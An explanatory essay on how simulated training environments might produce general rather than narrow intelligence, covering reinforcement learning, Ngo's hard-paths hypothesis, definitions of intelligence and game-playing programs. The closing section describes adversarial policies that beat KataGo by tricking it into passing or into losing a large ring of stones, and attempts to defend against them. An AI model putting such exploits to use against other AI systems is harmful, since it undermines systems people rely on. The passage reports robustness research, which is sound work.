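# Designing simulated environments that produce general intelligence

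## What a training environment is, and the two questions to ask of it

A training environment is the world in which an AI system acts while its developers train it. Most are simulated. Examples include video games, mazes, generators of logic puzzles, and sealed-off computers on which the system edits files and runs programs. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trains language models in a fairly typical set: a mock web shop, a question-answering task with search results attached, a household to explore, a grid world, and a game of crafting items in Minecraft. Developers use simulations because practising in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the example of a driving system that would otherwise make its mistakes on real roads.

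A system that trains in an environment for long enough often becomes good at the tasks in that environment, but it may not become good at anything else. Narrow skill is high performance on one kind of task that does not carry over to others. General intelligence is the ability to perform well, or quickly learn to perform well, across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. The design problem is to determine what a simulated world must contain, and how its tasks must be arranged, for training in it to produce general intelligence.

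### Agents, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving a score. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is whatever it can perceive of the state of the world, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and the next observation. When the interaction divides naturally into separate runs, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze, each run is called an episode, and the next one starts afresh however the last one ended.

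Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's own motors and the calculation of the reward, even if the agent knows exactly how the reward is calculated.

The designer uses the reward to specify what counts as success. For chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Sutton and Barto warn against adding points for capturing pieces, because the agent might then find a way to capture pieces but lose the game.

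The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Li and colleagues write it as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of taking action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of all observations, actions and rewards so far. The history matters because a single observation may leave out something the agent saw earlier and still needs. What the agent should maximise is the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\right]$$

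Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead, and $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, because both the policy and the environment may involve chance.

An invented example, the lever room, illustrates these terms. The agent is in a room with four levers and a locked door. Its action at each step is to pull one lever, and an episode lasts ten pulls. The door opens only if the ten pulls match a particular sequence, which is the same in every episode. The reward is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it does not, and nothing the agent observes before the tenth pull shows whether its pulls so far are correct. A policy for this room is any rule that assigns a probability to each lever given the pulls so far. Pulling levers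 at random is one policy, and following a fixed list of ten pulls is another.

### How training changes a policy

In current systems the policy is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network acts without being told which actions are right. When an attempt earns reward, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actions in that attempt more probable in similar situations.

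Li and colleagues describe several algorithms of this kind for language models, including Group Relative Policy Optimization. In this algorithm, the model attempts the same problem several times and receives a reward for each attempt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed and earn 1, while six fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these values. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the policy very far in one update.

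This scheme gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so a pointless step in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the step that solved the problem. The difference between the two shows only over many attempts, some with the pointless step and some without it.

The method that works out how to shift the parameters is gradient descent. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing; in reinforcement learning one can simply take the expected reward with a minus sign in front. For each parameter, calculus gives the amount by which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats:

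$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. In practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from a small random sample of data or attempts, so people usually call it *stochastic* gradient descent.

If a network had only two parameters, their values would fix a point on a map, and the loss would be the height of the ground at that point. This surface is called the loss landscape. Training is like walking downhill on it when you can feel the slope underfoot but can't see into the distance. The walker may end up in a local minimum, a hollow from which every direction leads upwards, even though there is far lower ground beyond the ridge. A real network's landscape has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, so the picture is loose, but gradient descent does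 use only local information. It can therefore settle on a solution much worse than the best one the same network could represent.

### The two stages of making a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes this probability as $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model practises this prediction on a very large body of mostly human-written text. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of about 4.6. Gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to reduce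 this loss. Pretraining has no environment in the strict sense, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

In the second stage, developers apply reinforcement learning. The language model is now the policy, and its actions are mainly the tokens it writes. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) gives the usual objective, the expected value of a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives once the answer is complete. The environment can take different forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it is a second network that is trained on people's judgements of answers and scores what the model writes. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this reward model as serving as the environment. *RLVE* (2025) uses 400 environments that are ordinary programs, each of which generates problems and checks the answers by algorithm. In other kinds of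 environment, the model issues commands and gets back the output of its code or the contents of a web page.

The harness is the software between the model and the world. It shows the model its observations, passes on its actions and determines what it can remember. Van Duijn and colleagues count the harness as part of the agent. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, most of it would belong to the environment, since the model usually cannot change it at will. Either way, changing the harness can change the problem that the same network faces.

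Describing training as two stages is a simplification, because developers often add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good behaviour, commonly produced by a stronger model. The order of the stages matters for environment design because reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a pretrained network, whereas an agent in a classic game experiment often starts from random parameters.

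### Ngo's two questions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave the problem its present form in a short July 2020 post, *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (Ngo 2020). He observed that people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) tend to look at computing power and algorithms, and argued that environments matter more than they may first appear to. He later told Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that by AGI he means AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks, though he conceded that this definition is not precise.

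Ngo assumes a training environment or dataset, a training algorithm, and a class of models that can implement an AGI with the right parameters. He then asks how much the AGIs in that class outperform the non-AGIs, or how much lower they sit in the loss landscape. If a narrow system can score just as well, the environment does not favor a general one.

He also asks how straightforward the path to an AGI is. This depends on whether the local slopes between the starting point and the general systems mostly point towards those systems, and on how deep the local minima are along the way. An environment can do well on one question and badly on the other. For example, general systems might score far higher than everything else but lie behind a ridge that gradient descent never crosses.

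The argument does not require a sharp division between AGIs and other systems, though Ngo's wording suggests one. He told Filan that he does not think of AGI as something a system either has or lacks. The first question works equally well as a comparison between more general and less general systems.

Ngo builds two hypotheses from the two questions. The easy-paths hypothesis is that there are many environments where AGIs dramatically outperform non-AGIs and where training can also reach AGIs by favourable paths. The hard-paths hypothesis is that environments, even large ones that combine many separate tasks, rarely encourage general intelligence in this straightforward way. If that is right, most training runs will get stuck in local minima where the system has only specialised skills, unless the environment has particular features that prevent it. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*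 mentions candidates including realistic simulation, certain kinds of human feedback, and autocurricula, in which other learning agents keep changing the problem.

The hard-paths hypothesis can be true even if an AGI would be the optimal policy in most environments, as Rohin Shah pointed out when he summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter a few days later. It is enough that no path to the AGI is steeper than the other paths. Gradient descent follows the steepest slope down from its current point, so it can take a sharp drop towards a narrow system instead of a gentle slope that leads all the way to a general one. Ngo endorsed Shah's summary.

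In the conversation with Filan, he gave his own example of the gap between an optimum and what selection actually produces, though it concerns motives, not intelligence. Humans have bred dogs for a long time. In some abstract sense, the signal breeders send would favour a dog that took over the world, yet breeding has not pushed dogs' motives in that direction, and nobody worries about it.

Both hypotheses depend on the learner. Ngo notes that with a perfect optimiser the hills in the landscape would not matter, and only the first question would be left. He assumes something close to present-day stochastic gradient descent, and models without strong built-in leanings towards one kind of solution, so that the environment largely determines what they learn. Both hypotheses also depend on where the learner starts. A network fresh from pretraining begins reinforcement learning at a different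 place in the landscape from a network with random parameters, and an environment may have an easy path from one place but not from the other.

What counts as "many" or "rare" also depends on the population of environments, which Ngo does not specify. Easy paths could be very rare among environments generated at random but fairly common among those that a competent researcher would think of building.

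## When an environment demands general intelligence

Ngo's first question was whether general systems outscore narrow ones in a given environment. The answer depends partly on what counts as general, which researchers have not settled. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six rival definitions of intelligence, notes that none is widely accepted, and proposes another. Three definitions matter most here because each would lead a designer to build a different set of environments.

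### Three definitions of the target

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then make the range as wide as they can, by counting every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much.

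Under this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low intelligence, since it plays one complex game superbly but does badly in every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that agent can exploit some regularity in almost any environment.

Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. The ranking of two agents can also change with the reference computer. Legg and Hutter deliberately exclude the agent's use of computing resources from the measure. They argue that if a rat had human-level abilities, we would not think it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

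A designer who followed this definition would generate environments at random, simple ones more often than complex ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes a practical test along these lines. The test uses only games, counts the logarithm of a game's running time as part of the game's complexity, and gives the agent a fixed amount of time. The agent uses some of that time to learn, with rewards that don't count toward its score, and decides when to switch to the attempts that do.

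Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to any single absolute scale. Human intelligence, he argues, is broad but still specialised. People find near-optimal routes through a small set of points, but when the goal is the longest route instead of the shortest, they do worse than one of the simplest known heuristics. He therefore ties intelligence to a chosen scope of tasks, and defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill there. With some indices left out, his formula is:

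$$I=\underset{T\in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}P_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the person measuring places on solving it. The sum runs over the possible courses of training $C$ that lead the system to a solution, each with its probability $P_C$. The denominator adds up the information the system had about the task. $P_T$ is the system's priors, the share of the solution present before training, and $E_{T,C}$ is its experience, the relevant new information it received during training.

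Generalisation difficulty, $GD_{T,C}$, is the fraction of a task's shortest real solution that would still have to be written if one already had the system as it was before training and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations. If that program already solves the new situations, the value is 0 and the task contributes nothing to the score, however hard it looks. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* concludes that developers can produce skill with unlimited data or built-in knowledge, and that such skill is no evidence of intelligence. A designer persuaded by this would choose the scope first and then give the learner situations that differ from those it practised on. Chollet built his ARC puzzles on that principle. He does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and a 2024 dialogue called *On a measure of intelligence* raises the doubt that,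 although efficient learning is surely one manifestation of intelligence, the ordinary notion may be wider.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop intelligence altogether and measure generality, which they define as average performance over a distribution of tasks:

$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right]$$

$Q$ gives the probability of each task $t$, and $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s performance on it, from 0 to 1. The designer's main decision is which tasks to include in $Q$ and how often each occurs. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same mean performance even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so they also look at how success falls as difficulty rises.

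### Demand as a gap in score

These definitions rate agents. For environments, the corresponding notion is demand. An environment demands general intelligence to the extent that general policies outscore the best narrow ones in it:

$$D_B(\mu)=\max_{\pi\in G_B}J_\mu(\pi)-\max_{\pi\in N_B}J_\mu(\pi)$$

$G_B$ and $N_B$ are the general and the narrow policies that fit within a budget $B$ of memory and computing power, and $J_\mu$ is the expected return in environment $\mu$. The budget is necessary, as the lever room shows.

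Ten pulls on four levers allow $4^{10}$ sequences. That equals $2^{20}$, a little over a million, so a policy needs 20 bits to store one code. With a single room, memorising the code earns full marks and there is no demand for anything cleverer. Now suppose that there are many rooms with different codes, and that marks on each wall spell out the code in some script. A policy can hold a list of codes, or it can hold a rule for reading the script. If the rule takes 20,000 bits and a list of $N$ codes takes $20N$, the list is the cheaper policy up to 1,000 rooms and the rule is cheaper beyond that. (A list also needs some way to tell the rooms apart, which would lower the threshold a little.)

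Being cheaper is not the same as scoring higher. The reward is still 1 for an open door, whichever policy opened it, and the scores separate only when the list no longer fits in memory. If every room is equally likely and lucky guesses are ignored, the figures come out like this:

| Memory for the policy | Number of rooms | Best list of codes | Rule for reading marks | Demand for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
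| 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.05 | does not fit | none |
| 30,000 bits | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

An agent with 30,000 bits of memory has to learn the rule to succeed in the same 10,000 rooms, but an agent with a million bits can memorise the list instead. The larger agent may still find the rule if its training favours short policies, since the rule is a tenth of the length of the list, but the reward doesn't favour the rule over the list. So giving a learner more memory can make a fixed set of rooms less demanding. A designer can avoid this by continually generating new rooms, so that no finite list covers them all. Experiments are needed to find out how many environments it takes for real learners to stop memorising.

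Computing power matters in a similar way. If reading the script took an hour of calculation and agents had only a minute in the room, an agent that had stored a few codes would beat one that understood the script perfectly.

In Chollet's measure, generalisation difficulty is near its maximum with fewer than 1,000 training rooms, because the shortest program that opens them all is the list, and almost the whole rule still has to be written before the agent can handle a new room. With more than 1,000, the shortest program is the rule itself, and generalisation difficulty drops to zero. The abundance of rooms that makes an environment good for training therefore also makes success in it weak evidence of intelligence by Chollet's standard, so a good test may have to look quite different from a good training environment.

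The agent that reads the wall marks can generalise only across lever rooms, and it would be useless at chess or in a room with a different script. An environment demands generality only over some range of tasks, so one that requires generalising within a single family of puzzles may not demand general intelligence. To do that, it would also have to vary the scripts, the levers and the kind of problem, until no rule written for one family could perform as well as a policy that worked out new rules as it went.

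Making an environment more complex does not necessarily make it require general intelligence. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment in which the agent receives the maximum reward whatever it does. The environment may be nearly impossible to predict, but doing nothing is still optimal. They consider a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex.

Their playground slide is a subtler case. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a reward sixteen times the size. Always choosing "climb" earns the maximum reward, because at the top the agent slides down whichever action it picks. The task therefore requires no planning, yet an agent that learns only which action gives the most reward on the next step will mostly sit at the bottom. Since planners can beat short-sighted learners even where a fixed routine does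 as well as planning, a designer who wants to know what an environment demands has to look for such a routine.

### Random worlds and big worlds

*On More Realistic Environment Distributions for Defining, Evaluating and Developing Intelligence* (José Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and colleagues, 2011) argues that environments sampled at random in Legg and Hutter's manner would hardly ever require social intelligence, because they would hardly ever contain other intelligent agents. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight in the sampling, and describing an intelligent opponent or partner takes many bits. If a competent opponent adds 1,000 bits, the environment's weight falls by a factor of $2^{1000}$, a number with over 300 digits. The paper proposes filling the environments with agents that did well in earlier rounds, a scheme called the Darwin–Wallace distribution.

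The argument is strong for agents written directly into an environment, but weaker for agents that evolve there. A short program could in principle simulate a world in which intelligent creatures eventually evolve, and that world would have a high weight if environments were weighted by description length alone. But nobody knows how common such programs are, and they could take an enormous amount of time to run, so a designer with a finite computer probably has to add the other agents by hand or train them alongside the learner.

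In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It can't represent the right action for every situation, so it must rely on approximations. They infer that an agent may do better to keep learning, using its limited capacity for the part of the world it is in now, than to settle on one fixed policy. Bigger computers won't necessarily change this, because the world contains other agents whose computers are growing too.

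The hypothesis places real problems in the rows of the lever-room table where the list does not fit. Most simulated environments are not in those rows by default. A maze or a board game may be tiny compared with the network that trains on it, so a designer who wants the pressures of a big world has to enlarge the world or restrict the agent. Size, like elaborateness, is not enough, because an agent in a huge world with a constant reward doesn't need to learn anything. And an agent that is far too small for its world may do best with a few crude habits, as in the first row, where the rule does not fit and the short list works better.

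### What a competent agent must know

One can try to prove what an environment demands of an agent, and Jonathan Richens and his co-authors have done this for knowledge of how the world works. They assume that an agent performs well across a large family of situations, then prove that anyone with access to its policy could extract a model of its environment.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that sees part of its environment and then makes a decision. The environment then changes in some known way, and the agent must still decide well without retraining. Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella by looking at a barometer. As long as nobody interferes, it doesn't need to know whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. But if someone might jam the needle or change the pressure, the agent has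 to respond differently in the two cases, and a policy that gets both right encodes the direction of causation.

The changes they consider are interventions on any variable in the environment, and random mixtures of interventions. The agent's regret is the shortfall between its expected score and the best possible one. They prove that, for almost all environments of this kind, the policies of an agent with zero regret under every such change determine the full causal model of everything that affects its score. If the regret is small but above zero, the model recovered from the policies is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret.

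The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose taking the umbrella is better by an amount $a$ under one intervention, and leaving it is better by an amount $b$ under another. If the first intervention happens with probability $p$ and the second otherwise, the best decision changes where $pa=(1-p)b$. If the agent switches at $p=0.25$, we can infer that $a$ is three times $b$. With enough mixtures of interventions, these switching points determine the probabilities and the causal links.

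The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on all the variables, and its decision must not affect the environment. The second requirement suits classification and prediction but excludes nearly every game. Richens and Everitt say it mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the result to extend to agents whose actions have consequences.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do treat agents that act on their environment, though they vary the goals and keep the world fixed. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of it, its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate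 $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n=51$ and about 0.03 when $n=501$. Goal length matters more than reliability. Even an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

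The model can be estimated from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a lever opens a hatch with some unknown probability, and the agent can choose between two goals: the hatch opens at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or it opens more than 30 times. The agent's choice indicates which goal it is more likely to achieve. Repeating the offer with other numbers, and noting where the choice switches, gives an estimate of the probability. The proof uses either-or goals of this general kind, and needs only $n$ of them, not every possible goal. This is encouraging for designers because a small set of simple but long tasks could be enough to require a detailed model.

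Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that must be met on the next step while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. They tested the extraction method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the recovered models had a low average error. The error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents mastered goals of greater length $n$.

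An agent needs to know more when the world varies than when only its goals vary. If two things always change together in the same time step, the agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. But if somebody may interfere with one of them, the agent needs to know which is the cause.

In the 2024 result the agent is told which change has occurred. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, remove that help. Their agent is in one of several worlds and must work out which from what happens to it. Suppose that two worlds both lead to the same state, and that the good actions there are entirely different in the two worlds. Any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must then have different contents in memory when it arrives. In their notation this holds if the agent's loss in each world is below

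$$\tfrac12\,\rho\,\gamma^{T}\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$$

where $\rho$ is a lower limit on the probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the shared state, $T$ is the latest step at which it does so, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the cost of a wrong action there. If the agent always arrives at step 10, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a gap of 1, the limit is about 0.45.

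Yamin and colleagues' condition helps a designer identify sets of worlds that create little or no need for memory. If some action is good in both worlds, the agent may not need to distinguish them. A thousand worlds with different colours and layouts create no need for memory if the right move at each junction is always the same. Worlds also create little need for memory if they differ only in a state that the agent seldom reaches, or reaches so late that discounting makes the reward negligible.

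These theorems establish less than the papers' titles suggest. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a model, but do not show that the agent uses it to plan. The proof applies to any policy that meets the performance condition, including an enormous table with an answer for every goal. The results therefore don't settle whether an agent will memorise or generalise, which still depends on its budget. The models also describe only one environment or one family of related ones, so an agent with a perfect model of a 20-state world may be unable to learn about a different world. Every theorem assumes an agent that already performs well, so none shows how a learner could become such an agent.

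### Whether reward is enough

In "Reward is enough" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton tried to show how an environment that demands general intelligence could lead an agent to acquire it. They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. Their argument has three premises, some more secure than others.

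The opening premise is that one number, the reward, can represent the agent's goal. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that natural and artificial agents often face several conflicting objectives, and that a separate number for each represents them better. They add that an extremely capable agent with a single reward would be dangerous even if training could produce it. David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be written as a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent visits two rooms in turn and should pull the same lever in both, either left or right. If left-left and right-right both earn the maximum, left and right must each be a best choice in both rooms, so left-right earns the maximum too. The designer can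 fix this case by letting the reward also depend on the previous pull.

Neither criticism seems to rule out the narrower hope that matters for environment design. A designer would need to reward only one goal, rather than express every goal as a reward, provided that pursuing that one goal well required general intelligence.

The next premise is that the environment requires general intelligence. Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose only reward comes from food. To keep itself fed, it must recognise good nuts, control its body, remember where it buried its stores, plan for the winter and keep other squirrels from stealing them. A very simple reward can therefore call for many abilities if the world is rich enough. This is plausible in the natural world, but it is an open question for each simulation, because a simulated squirrel might have a shortcut that no real squirrel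 has, such as a spot where nuts reappear every ten steps. To establish that a simulation requires general intelligence, the designer has to look for the best narrow policy.

The remaining premise is that an agent will acquire the abilities its environment demands. Silver and colleagues reason that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to gain more reward, the abilities its environment repeatedly demands must eventually appear in its behaviour. The argument depends almost entirely on this condition. In the original lever room, only the right code earns the highest score, but a random policy opens the door about once in a million episodes and gets no hint in between. A learner that does improve may still get stuck in one of the local minima described by Ngo's hard-paths hypothesis. Silver and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee how much experience a learner would need, and that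 one can construct environments in which learning fails, but they conjecture that powerful learners in complex environments will succeed in practice.

Showing that an environment demands an ability therefore does not show that a learner will acquire it. Richens and Everitt draw the same distinction, though their theorem might seem to support "Reward is enough". They write that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that this does not imply that a simple reward signal is sufficient for learning one.

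The training data may lack the information an agent needs to tell cause from effect, which would be a problem even for a perfect optimiser that had no trouble with search or local minima. Readings of a gauge's needle and the pressure, taken while nobody interferes, are generally compatible with causation in either direction. A billion more readings will not help unless the learner brings some further assumption. To produce an agent that can cope with a jammed needle, a training environment has to let the learner jam it or see what happens when somebody else does.

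## Hard games and tests that narrow skill can master

An environment's demand for general intelligence is the margin by which general policies outscore the best narrow ones. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to that margin. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers in your head is close to impossible for most people, but a few lines of ordinary software can do it exactly. Tidying a stranger's kitchen has been far harder to automate, even though most adults find it easy.

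AI researchers have mixed the two up before, and Ngo rests much of his case for the hard-paths hypothesis on that history. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Experts thought that some task, such as playing chess at world-champion level, required general intelligence.
2. A system mastered the task.
3. The system could do nothing else.
4. So a task's difficulty for people is poor evidence that it demands general intelligence.

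The evidence that experts thought a game required general intelligence is strongest for chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be a general intelligence. The evidence for Go is weaker. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that when a program reached grandmaster level at Go in 2016, experts in computer games had expected this to be at least ten years away. But they could have made that forecast without believing that Go requires general intelligence.

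The roboticist Hans Moravec offered a reason why people misjudge which tasks are hard for machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers can match adults at draughts or intelligence tests much more easily than they can match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that our ancestors evolved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and we do it slowly and badly. If he was right, how hard a task feels partly reflects how badly our brains suit it, and is a poor guide to what a machine would need.

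The game programs below date from 1997 to 2019, but they are still worth studying for how each one succeeded without general ability.

### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It combined a search with an evaluation function. The search generates the positions that could arise over the next several moves. The evaluation function scores each position at the end of the search, giving higher scores to positions that are better for the program. The program then works backwards from these scores to choose a move, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will pick the lowest. Alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work. Once one reply shows that a move is worse than another already examined, the program can skip the other replies to that move.

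Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) credit Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to several things, including a single-chip search engine, a large number of processors working in parallel, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Deep Blue at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov at two. A machine that searches this fast can play well without the excellent judgement a human player needs to choose which few positions to examine.

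DeepMind's AlphaZero did without the handcrafted chess knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes a board position and produces two things: a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. During training the program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ to decide which lines to follow. This search yields a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than the network's own. When the game ends with result $z$, gradient descent reduces the loss

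$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term penalises wrong forecasts, the middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search produced, and the last term discourages large parameters. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better move probabilities for the network to train on.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program that relied on brute-force search. In their final 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so strong chess does not require brute-force search. AlphaZero relied instead on practice, playing 44 million training games, about 240 times as many as a person would play in fifty years at ten games a day.

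AlphaZero could practise on 44 million games of chess because the rules never change and it had a perfect copy of them. It used the rules to work out where each move led, to recognise the end of a game and to score it, so its search considered only positions that could really arise. A program that planned a company's next ten years in the same way would have to use a simulator that was wrong in places, and the errors would build up with each step. The rules of chess also determine who won, so scoring the games took only computing time and no human judges.

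AlphaZero's training algorithm is much more general than Deep Blue's program, since it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost the same settings. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so the network that mastered chess had never learned Go. Ngo's questions are about the policy that training produces, and each of these policies was narrow.

### Go, and the programs that beat Go programs

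Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, and for years the best programs were no better than strong amateurs. They improved after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations instead of trying to check every move, as older programs did. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this type of search with neural networks. It first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by playing itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Go also has the fixed rules, exact simulation and automatic scoring that helped in chess.

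Later experiments showed how narrow this skill can be, even within Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play like AlphaZero. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but could not look inside the network. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

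The adversary first won by getting KataGo to pass at the wrong moment, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

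The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was usually 99% until shortly before the end, often until the move before the capture. A co-author who is a Go expert studied the adversary's games, learned the method and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

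*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three ways to remove the weakness. The first was already in use by KataGo's developer, who had added ring positions to its training games. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary, but a newly trained adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. The second was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, then won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. The third was to replace KataGo's type of network with a quite different one, a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks.

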